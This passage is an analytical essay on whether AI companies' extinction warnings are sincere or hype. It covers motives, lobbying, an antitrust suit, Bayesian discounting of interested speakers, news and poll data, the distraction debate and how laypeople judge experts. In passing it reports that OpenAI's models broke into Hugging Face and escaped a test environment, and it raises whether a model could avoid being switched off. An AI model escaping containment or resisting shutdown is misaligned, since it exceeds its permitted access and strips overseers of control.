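Anthropic has also lost government business over safety, though for a different reason. It would not agree to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead customers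 to delay or drop purchases, and that its position on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). This is decent evidence that the company will give up some money on principle, but it is not evidence about extinction warnings, since the dispute was over contract terms.

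### People with nothing to sell

People warned that machines might escape human control long before anyone could invest in such machines. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, suggested in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and might eventually take control. In 1960 Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that a machine might pursue a purpose that people had given it but did not really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, and added the condition that they must be docile enough to tell us how to control them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded and seven years before Anthropic was.

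So the fear did not begin as marketing, and some founders already had it when they started their companies. Companies could still have used a sincere fear to sell AI later, and the early warnings could still be wrong. Turing had never seen a language model and was arguing from first principles.

Some of the best-known people warning about AI today don't sell it either. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, is a professor at Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, has spent his career mainly at a university. Others, like Hinton and Coxon, gave something up. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although by his account this put most of his family's wealth at risk. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares.

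These people may have other interests, since a professor can win grants, fame or a book contract by warning about AI. But a professor without shares doesn't get richer when Anthropic's valuation rises, and the third premise depends on that kind of interest. Warnings from inside the companies do get the most attention. When someone resigns from Anthropic with a warning, it makes headlines because of where they worked. Russell has given much the same warning for over a decade and reached far fewer readers.

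Employees and executives have also asked for limits on their own companies. Many signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, but Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so it was hardly a protest against management. According to a TechRadar article also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, Amodei promised in his September essay to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems without waiting for rivals to do the same. That could embarrass Anthropic, because the evaluators are supposed to report on incidents.

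Slowing down would be a much greater sacrifice, and no company has offered to do it alone. Axios compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each loses by being the only one to cooperate. A sincere company in that position would offer to slow down if the others did, but so would an insincere one that expected the others to refuse, so the offer is poor evidence of sincerity, especially as both Trump and the Chinese government soon rejected the idea. Luria pointed out that the laboratories had not announced any halt to training: "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down." Actually pausing training is better evidence. OpenAI did so after its models broke into Hugging Face, though it had an obvious security problem to fix at the time.

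### Rules that shut out rivals

Another version of the argument is that companies use warnings to seek regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for instance by making it too expensive for newcomers to compete. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said in 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with free, open models. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar case that year by drawing a comparison with Prohibition, when Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was evil and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it was good for business. He argued that calls to restrict AI also come from both sincere believers and people who stand to profit.

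Safety rules can burden small companies more than large ones. If a new law required a safety audit costing $10 million, Anthropic, which took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, could easily afford it, but a start-up with ten employees might close.

Whether a rule helps the big companies depends on how lawmakers write it, which people can check. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI that Anthropic supported, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so small rivals avoid them. A licence requirement for every developer would be much more suspicious. A slowdown that applied only to the leading laboratories would hurt them, and the analyst Dan Ives told investors that Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up. A slowdown would favour the leaders only if it also stopped the developers behind them from advancing.

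One part of Amodei's position does fit his company's commercial interest closely. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world, and Chinese companies compete with his. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry, also not a neutral judge, complained of "fearmongering".

The companies' lobbying doesn't fully fit the regulatory capture explanation either. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models. The next month Time magazine reported that OpenAI had been lobbying European officials to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act. That would make little sense for a company that wanted strict rules to keep out competitors, but it would make sense for one that wanted to look responsible while avoiding obligations. Ramón López de Mántaras, a Spanish AI researcher, seems to suspect a similar motive. "There is marketing,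 there is distraction and there is an attempt to shirk responsibility," he said of the warnings, as quoted in SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026).

Opponents of regulation don't agree on why AI companies would want it. David Sacks, an investor close to Trump, has long accused Anthropic of using safety fears for political advantage. Trump asked why the industry's leaders would want rules that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules are unlikely to both help these companies' business and bankrupt them.

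### The lawsuit over slowing down

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes their case. Rivals who agree to compete less can charge the same price for a worse product, and antitrust law forbids many agreements of that kind. The plaintiffs say the companies made such an agreement, mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the other leaders endorsed it. They say it began with the July statement.

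The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing on a pace among themselves. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for safety rules or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had anticipated the problem and, in the essay, asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for one, which may have been unwise to post. Senator Josh Hawley had already told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption.

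The sales argument is that talk of danger brings in money to build faster, whereas the suit alleges that it gives competitors an excuse to build more slowly and keep charging the same. Luria's remark about cloud companies living off their existing data centres shows how that could be profitable. But the allegations don't prove an agreement or a motive. Public agreement with an essay is not necessarily a contract, and if Luria is also right that nobody has slowed down, the subscribers have lost nothing so far.

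The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. He too has an interest in being believed, but his use of the danger to argue a case does not show that AI is harmless.

### Sceptics and donors

People who play the danger down can profit as well. Nvidia sells more chips when companies build AI faster, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has repeatedly criticised "doomer" talk. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups that would have to obey new rules. In 2025 that firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured strict AI regulation. LeCun's company is developing an alternative to language models, so he gains if investors see them as a dead end.

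Academic sceptics also have a stake, though a smaller one. Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, told the SMC Spain briefing that there is no basis for claiming "we are on the brink of an existential risk". He also complained that governments have neglected public investment in AI research, the kind of money that pays for centres like his. This doesn't make him wrong, and it would be unfair to hold his funding against him while ignoring a safety researcher's funding.

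Much of the money for research on AI catastrophe has come from a small number of donors who already believed in the danger. Researchers who depend on them have an incentive not to conclude that the risk is negligible, because that could end the programme that paid for their work. Some donors also have ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder in the field, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and got a seat on its board. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. He had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

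These ties are a reason to check the research carefully, but they haven't made everyone loyal to Anthropic. On the day of the company's share sale, Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, accused it of warning the public about self-improving AI while boasting to investors about its lead in the technology. Such criticism makes it unlikely that Tallinn meant the institute to advertise his investment.

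### How far to discount an interested speaker

Everyone in this dispute has some interest, so throwing out all interested testimony would leave hardly anything. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a way to discount it instead. The listener needs three numbers: how likely the danger seemed beforehand, how likely this person would be to warn if the danger were serious, and how likely they would be to warn if it were not. The formula is

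P(serious | warning) = P(serious) × P(warning | serious) ÷ P(warning),

where P(warning) is the overall chance of hearing the warning, whether the danger is serious or not.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious. An executive would warn of it 90% of the time if it were serious and, because warnings are good for business, 60% of the time if it were not. In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be serious in 100, and the executive would warn in 90 of those and in 540 of the other 900. The danger is serious in 90 of the 630 cases with a warning, or about 14%, so the warning raises the listener's estimate by only about four percentage points.

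Someone who stands to lose a lot by speaking up would warn with probability 0.5 if the danger were serious and 0.05 if it were not. The listener would then hear a warning in 50 serious worlds and 45 others, so the estimated probability of serious danger rises to about 53%. This speaker is less likely than the executive to warn in either case, but the warning is much stronger evidence because the ratio between the two probabilities is 10, compared with 1.5 for the executive.

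All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often AI executives would warn in a world where AI was safe. The same method works for other speakers, again with invented figures and a starting estimate of 10%:

| What the listener hears | Probability if the danger is serious | Probability if it is not | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executive warns | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
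| The executive gives no warning | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3% |
| Someone warns at great personal cost | 0.5 | 0.05 | 53% |
| Someone warns at great cost, but might well be sincerely mistaken | 0.5 | 0.25 | 18% |
| A chip seller dismisses the danger | 0.6 | 0.9 | 7% |

When an executive has every reason to warn about AI, their silence is more informative than a warning. A personal sacrifice is also much weaker evidence that a warning is true if the speaker could easily be sincerely mistaken. Coxon's lost shares make it unlikely that he was lying, but people who already fear AI may be more likely to join a company like Anthropic, and colleagues who talk every day can share the same mistake. Both effects would make sincere warnings more likely even if there were no serious danger.

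Shared mistakes also make it risky to rely on the number of people giving warnings. If five executives warned and the listener treated their warnings as independent, applying the ratio of 1.5 five times would raise the estimate from 10% to about 46%. If all five were repeating the same internal report or protecting the same share price, the estimate should stay near 14%, the result of one warning.

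A motive can help a listener judge how far to trust someone and what that person might leave out, but it can't make a claim false. Suppose the critics are right that AI companies would issue the same warnings whether or not AI was dangerous. The warnings then aren't evidence either way, so a listener who thought there was a 10% chance that AI was dangerous has no reason to change that estimate. A critic who wants to rule out the danger needs evidence about AI itself.

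A company's motive is also a weak reason to dismiss evidence that other people can check. OpenAI has an interest in looking powerful, but that is no reason to doubt a break-in that Hugging Face had already found for itself.

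## Whether hype dominates the debate and draws attention from present harms

Even a sincere and well-supported warning can get too much attention. Mitchell said this about Hinton's warnings in 2023, and other critics say that extinction dominates the whole debate while people ignore the harm AI already does.

To test whether talk of extinction dominates the debate, we have to specify whether we mean the news, laws and official documents, research funding, or the public's worries. Attention in one doesn't always bring attention in the others. A subject can fill the newspapers for a month without affecting research budgets, and a ministry can write important rules that no newspaper reports.

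The share of attention a subject gets doesn't show whether it is exaggerated. The new coronavirus dominated the news in March 2020 and deserved to. The claims made about a subject can also be entirely exaggerated even if it gets only 1% of the coverage.

### How much of the news is about extinction

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles about AI that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, go through 42,853 articles. It found 16,312 that described at least one negative effect of AI, and sorted the effects by type:

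| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (lost jobs, economic trouble, political deception) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination, copyright) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health, loss of creativity) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abusive or dangerous material) | 8.3% |
| Existential (extinction, loss of control, misaligned AI) | 7.2% |
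| Environmental | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can mention several risks. About 1,180 articles mentioned an existential risk, which is less than 3% of all the articles the model processed. Discrimination appeared in 13% of the articles about harm, and privacy in nearly 14%. So existential risk did not dominate this coverage. There is a much stronger case that environmental harm was neglected.

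The count is rough. GPT-4o put about 15% of 1,060 examples in a plainly wrong category, judged against the researchers' own sorting. The sample also leaves out many newspaper articles because the researchers' software could not get past paywalls. And an article counts the same whether extinction is its headline or a passing remark. But these flaws would have to be enormous to turn 7% into a majority.

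The choice of categories matters more. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers sorted 12,385 articles from six countries under a different scheme, which put 20% of the American articles under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category includes chatbots with weak safeguards as well as AI wiping out humanity, so the figure doesn't measure coverage of extinction alone. Left-leaning American outlets wrote mostly about failures like weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote more about extinction. Even this broad category came well behind economic and environmental harm (37%) and deliberate misuse (31%).

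Critics also accuse journalists of the opposite fault, cheerleading for AI. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found the coverage more critical than these critics suggest.

All three samples end at least 22 months before Coxon resigned, so complaints in September 2026 that extinction was all over the news may have been right about that month. We would need a count for the whole year to tell whether the coverage was a spike or a lasting change.

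### What the public worries about

Several pollsters questioned Americans in the weeks after the resignation, and the headline figures for fear of extinction are high. Politico's poll, cited in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026), produced a figure of 63%. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented that figure as a measure of fear. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently describing the same poll, reported that about two-thirds saw a "moderate risk". Seeing a moderate risk is different from fearing it, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably call that moderate without being afraid. Neither headline means that 63% of Americans expect AI to end humanity.

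Other pollsters asked about concern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about the end of humanity. Quinnipiac's figure for all respondents is higher than YouGov's figure for liberals alone. "A potential threat to survival" is easier to agree with than "the end of humanity", which probably explains part of the gap, but the polls also used different samples on different days. To isolate the effect of the wording, a pollster would have to put each version to a random half of the same sample.

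The polls agree more on what worries people most. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of the university's poll results that Americans are "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm". According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans do worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but want to slow AI's development rather than stop it.

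The October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC let people express concern about both near and distant dangers. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, which suggests that he was also worried about more distant dangers.

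"Human control" is ambiguous here. A respondent could be thinking of a superintelligence that nobody can switch off, or of an insurance company that lets software reject claims. An advocate who cites the eight in ten respondents as support for preventing extinction assumes they meant the first.

Worry has grown mainly among liberals. In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. The share has since risen by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. A September poll in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar divide over AI's risks in general, which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called very serious. This fits poorly with the idea that people simply absorb their fears from the news, because right-leaning outlets in the worldwide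 sample had mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% of articles against 6.8%). Distrust of technology companies, or of a president who opposes regulating them, might explain the change better, but the polls can't establish that.

### The distraction argument

In June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal Nature published an editorial called *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The AI Now Institute, a research group whose director the editorial quotes, has reproduced its two main complaints. One is that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine drives countries to compete over it, which attracts investment and "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The other is that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation and excludes other communities.

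Neither complaint is quite about distraction. Both could be true even if present harms were getting more attention than ever. A fuller version appeared the same year in the magazine Noema, where Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, objected to making extinction a global priority. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Governments, researchers and funders have limited time, money and attention.
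2. Making extinction a global priority would use up a noticeable amount of these.
3. Otherwise they would spend that amount on more pressing problems, such as surveillance, disinformation and lost jobs.
4. It would do more good there.

Time and money are limited, and how much of them goes to the risk of extinction is an empirical question. That risk took up little of the news before 2025.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that attention taken away from extinction risk would go to AI's present harms. An editor who drops a story about extinction might replace it with one about a new phone. A donor who stops funding work on AI catastrophe might give the money to pandemic preparedness rather than to a group studying biased hiring software. Richards and colleagues partly allow for this, since they also worry about attention being drawn from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.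 This broader premise is easier to defend, but the argument is then no longer mainly about AI's present harms.

Whether the money would do more good elsewhere depends on how likely extinction is. Richards and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely and compare it to an asteroid strike, which people know could happen but spend little to prevent. They still want some research on extinction risk to continue. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied to Nature that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He added that the probabilities researchers give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This part of the distraction argument assumes that extinction is not a serious possibility, so it can't refute someone who thinks it is.

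*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the distraction argument from what critics had said in the press. In this version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies steer public attention towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. A further premise is that these effects distract from present harms. The paper examines whether each effect is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

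Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the launch of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear does. Executives are prominent in AI policy, as they are in other industries, and tobacco and energy executives gained that prominence while playing risks down. The paper finds little sign that companies keep directing public attention to future risks. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That same year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

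Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they grant that some trade-offs exist. They are persuasive about causes, because an effect that companies would have produced anyway is no reason to stop discussing extinction. Their example of Newsom's veto is weaker. It shows that the bill failed, but the argument is about how legislators spend their time, and they had already spent months on the bill. Both sides also have an interest in the debate. Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema article, is a vice president at Google.

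### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

One easily tested version of the distraction argument is that people who read about extinction may worry less about other harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

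Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read about AI's immediate harms, the third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing certain outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much impact they would have.

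The table compares people who read about extinction with the control group. A positive number means they gave a higher rating.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
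| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An experiment that tests many things will find some differences by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi corrected for that. After the correction, only three of these results are clear: both increases for existential harm and the February increase for immediate harm. The last result is the opposite of distraction, since reading about extinction also made people think AI more capable of immediate harm.

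The fall of 0.42 in May is the strongest support for the distraction argument. Its corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the June effect between −0.2 and +0.4 with 95% confidence, so a fall as large as May's looks unlikely, though a small one is possible. The paper's title is firmer than its stated finding of no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

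People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if existential harm means the end of humanity. Perhaps a ten-point scale can't show how much worse extinction would be, or people weren't really picturing it when they answered. Either way, the impact ratings are a crude measure, and the only sign of distraction from present harms came from them.

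The design has other limits. Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. The sample came from an online panel that was balanced for gender and political ideology but not otherwise representative. The rating scale also let participants give ten out of ten to both extinction and deepfakes, so it didn't test how they would divide a limited budget between the two, as a government must.

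*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the experiments show the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments do make it hard to maintain that headlines about extinction displace people's other worries. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible conclusion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that talk of lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health raises concern about AI more effectively than talk of extinction, and that talk of extinction has not led to lasting public action. Several of them work for groups that want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical reason to find out which messages work.

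### Laws and budgets

Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against the idea that individuals are being distracted from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, cautions that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A minister, for example, can stay worried about biased software and still have time for only one AI bill this year. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

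People who think hype dominates the debate can point to examples. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. A year later the Commission chose Bengio to chair a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, helped draft SB 1047. Bareis and colleagues also say that Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of US policymaking. That claim is odd, because he is an investor whose firm funds campaigns against strict AI rules.

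On the other side, President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. More examples from either side would not establish what share of AI policy is about extinction. That would require sorting every provision in a complete set of laws or official documents, and many provisions would apply to both present harms and extinction risk. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, could cover a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm as well as a model that breaks out of a test.

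Bareis and colleagues systematically reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, assessing their quality rather than their share of the debate. They found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", including speculative calculations of tipping points. This is closer to evidence of hype than any count of articles, although it depends on the reviewers' judgement of what is plausible. The review also excludes blogs, books and commentaries, where the reviewers acknowledge that most of this debate takes place.

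Research funding, like laws, is hard to sort into efforts against present harms and efforts against future risks. Richards and colleagues themselves say that work on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI would be useful now, and people who fear loss of control want that work too. Swoboda and colleagues reply to the distraction argument that organisations working on AI ethics have continued to receive funding. But those organisations might otherwise have received more. To show or rule out displacement, a researcher would need to know what funders would have done otherwise, perhaps by following individual donors or grant programmes before and after they took an interest in extinction risk.

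The two concerns do sometimes conflict in ways that a bigger budget wouldn't resolve. Limiting the release of downloadable models might keep a dangerous system from spreading beyond anyone's control, but Richards and colleagues point out that it could also make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies. A legislator voting on such a limit must decide which danger matters more.

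## Who counts as an expert on AI's dangers

A legislator who can't judge such a trade-off alone will ask an expert, and may then meet another who disagrees. Hinton thinks 10% is a reasonable estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him for work on the same kind of AI, thinks the danger is negligible. The legislator probably can't follow either one's technical arguments.

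In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) compared a layperson who hears experts disagree to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asked whether a layperson can check intellectual experts in a similar way.

Goldman defined an expert as someone who knows a large number of truths about a subject and can use them to answer new questions. By that standard, Hinton and LeCun can't both be experts on the danger of AI, because at least one of them is badly wrong about it. Goldman also allowed a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and what other researchers make of it but may have drawn the wrong conclusion. Nobody can yet show that they are an expert on AI catastrophe in the strong sense, so when a newspaper calls someone one, readers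 can safely assume only the weak sense.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman listed five things a layperson can look at: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Many arguments about AI risk are in ordinary language, but a layperson usually can't check their most important premises, such as whether training gives a model goals of its own. Goldman thought a layperson could still learn from how experts debate, since an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than an opponent who leaves some unanswered. He warned, however, that quick, smooth replies may only show practice at debating.

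Short posts and television interviews offer little of this evidence, but longer exchanges exist. The best-known book arguing that AI will cause human extinction is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) repeats the main complaint from his review of the book, that it gives a weak account of how AI would kill everyone. Anyone can read both and see whether the book answers this complaint.

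Counting heads is easier, but Goldman used Bayes' rule to show that it can be worth very little. Suppose that one expert, X, warns of a danger and another, Y, agrees. The odds that the danger is real are then

odds beforehand × [P(X warns | real) ÷ P(X warns | not real)] × [P(Y agrees | X warns, real) ÷ P(Y agrees | X warns, not real)].

Y's agreement adds evidence only if the last fraction is above 1, meaning Y would have been less likely to agree with X if X had been wrong. In an invented example, a listener starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. X's warning is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, so the estimate rises to 25%. If Y would agree with a correct X 80% of the time and with a mistaken X 40% of the time, Y's agreement raises the estimate to 40%. If Y would agree 80% of the time in both cases, the estimate stays at 25%, even though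 Y sometimes disagrees with X.

Goldman thought that people who work in the same field often take their views from the same few colleagues. Politicians do this too. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, recounts that Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts are warning about AI. Sanders may be right, but he is passing on what Hinton and others think, so a listener who has already heard Hinton should not count Sanders as a separate expert opinion. The same applies to a columnist who dismisses the danger because LeCun does.

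Credentials show that other experts once approved of someone's work. Hinton's and LeCun's prizes are for neural networks, and no university or professional body certifies people to predict human extinction. Ball called Coxon a junior researcher, while Marcus thought it absurd to describe him as entry-level after more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. His rank matters less than either suggests, because seniority in training models is mostly evidence of skill at training them.

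Financial interests are often easy to find, but nearly everyone in this dispute has some. Goldman worried more about a bias that a whole field shares, because it affects the members' agreement, credentials and praise for one another, and an outsider can hardly detect it. He mentioned research communities that habitually exaggerate their evidence to win funding, which could equally describe AI safety or the rest of AI research.

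Goldman considered track records perhaps the best evidence of expertise. He gives the example of an eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130. Hardly anyone today could tell whether a forecast of it is correct, but everyone in the street will know on the day. People who keep getting such forecasts right must know something about the subject. The test works poorly for human extinction, because nobody would be left to check the forecast if it happened. Experts do have records on smaller questions, such as how fast AI would improve, but success on those doesn't guarantee skill at predicting catastrophes.

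Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, questions whether experts deserve this much trust. He cites evidence that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than a novice's, and that they have much the same biases. A p(doom) is clearly a judgement under uncertainty. This evidence would be a reason to give less weight to Hinton's 10%, but not a reason for laypeople to prefer their own hunches, which it suggests are no better.

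### A question with several parts

Judging whether AI could cause a catastrophe takes several kinds of knowledge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a p(doom) estimate combines judgements about how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard alignment is, how well governments will cope and how AI might fail, and that there is no standard method for calculating one.

| Part of the question | Who knows most about it | What they may know little about |
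|---|---|---|
| Do AI models have goals of their own, and can developers find the bad ones? | Machine learning and alignment researchers | What a model could do with those goals outside the laboratory |
| How fast will models improve, and can they take over AI research? | Staff at frontier companies; economists who study innovation | Whether faster progress would end in disaster |
| Could a model escape and avoid being switched off? | Computer security specialists | What a future model would try to do |
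| Could a person or a machine use a disease to kill most of humanity? | Biologists and epidemiologists | How much AI adds to an attacker's abilities |
| Would companies and governments notice the danger and act in time? | Political scientists, regulators, accident investigators | How much warning the technology would give |
| What do all these answers add up to? | Forecasters with a proven record | The details of every other row |

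A few people know two or three of these subjects well, but no profession covers them all. Roman Yampolskiy has made this point against AI researchers who dismiss the danger, writing that "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert". The point also applies to his own p(doom), which is close to 100%, because nobody could be that sure of catastrophe without also being sure how governments will behave.

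Specialists who agree about their own subject can still give very different estimates of AI risk, because those estimates also depend on questions outside their field. Suppose that people lose control of AI only if four things happen: a company builds a system with harmful goals, nobody notices, the system escapes, and nobody manages to stop it. Two alignment researchers have studied only the first step, and they agree that it has a 90% chance of happening. One guesses 70% for each later step and arrives at about 31% for the whole chain. The other guesses 20% for each and arrives at about 0.7%. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than 40.

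Marcus complains that people who predict a war between humans and machines know "not the slightest thing about how war works". Soldiers and military historians are missing from most of this debate. But Marcus is not a specialist in war or politics either. He wrote in *Sam Altman says trust me* (Marcus, 2026) that he was "pretty confident" that if AI misuse killed as many people as Covid-19 did, at least 85% of the planet would support closing or even bombing data centres. He gave no source for that figure, and critics objected to Hubinger's 10% figure because it also lacked one.

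A later paper, also called *Experts*, describes a more modest definition of an expert as someone able to help laypeople think about a question. A security engineer who can explain how OpenAI's models got out of their test environment is an expert in this sense, even if she has no opinion about extinction. Such people are probably more useful to a legislator than another estimate of p(doom).

### Does working in the industry help?

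In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball attacks the assumption that the makers of a technology "know best" about it, and accuses the industry of cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations no one else can understand. His earlier article goes further, stating in a subheading that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators.

Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. His best evidence that insiders' warnings may not draw on special knowledge is a CNN interview with Coxon. Asked how AI could lead to extinction, Coxon pointed to the Hugging Face break-in, which had been in the news for weeks. Ball remarks that he could have made up the same story without any inside knowledge. He also thinks that prominent insiders speak outside their fields. According to Ball, Hinton's claims about AI and consciousness exasperate cognitive scientists, and drug developers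 are stunned when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, forecasts that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. The second example is a little unfair, since Hassabis won his Nobel Prize for using AI to predict protein shapes, which helps drug developers, although knowing a protein's shape is a long way from curing a disease.

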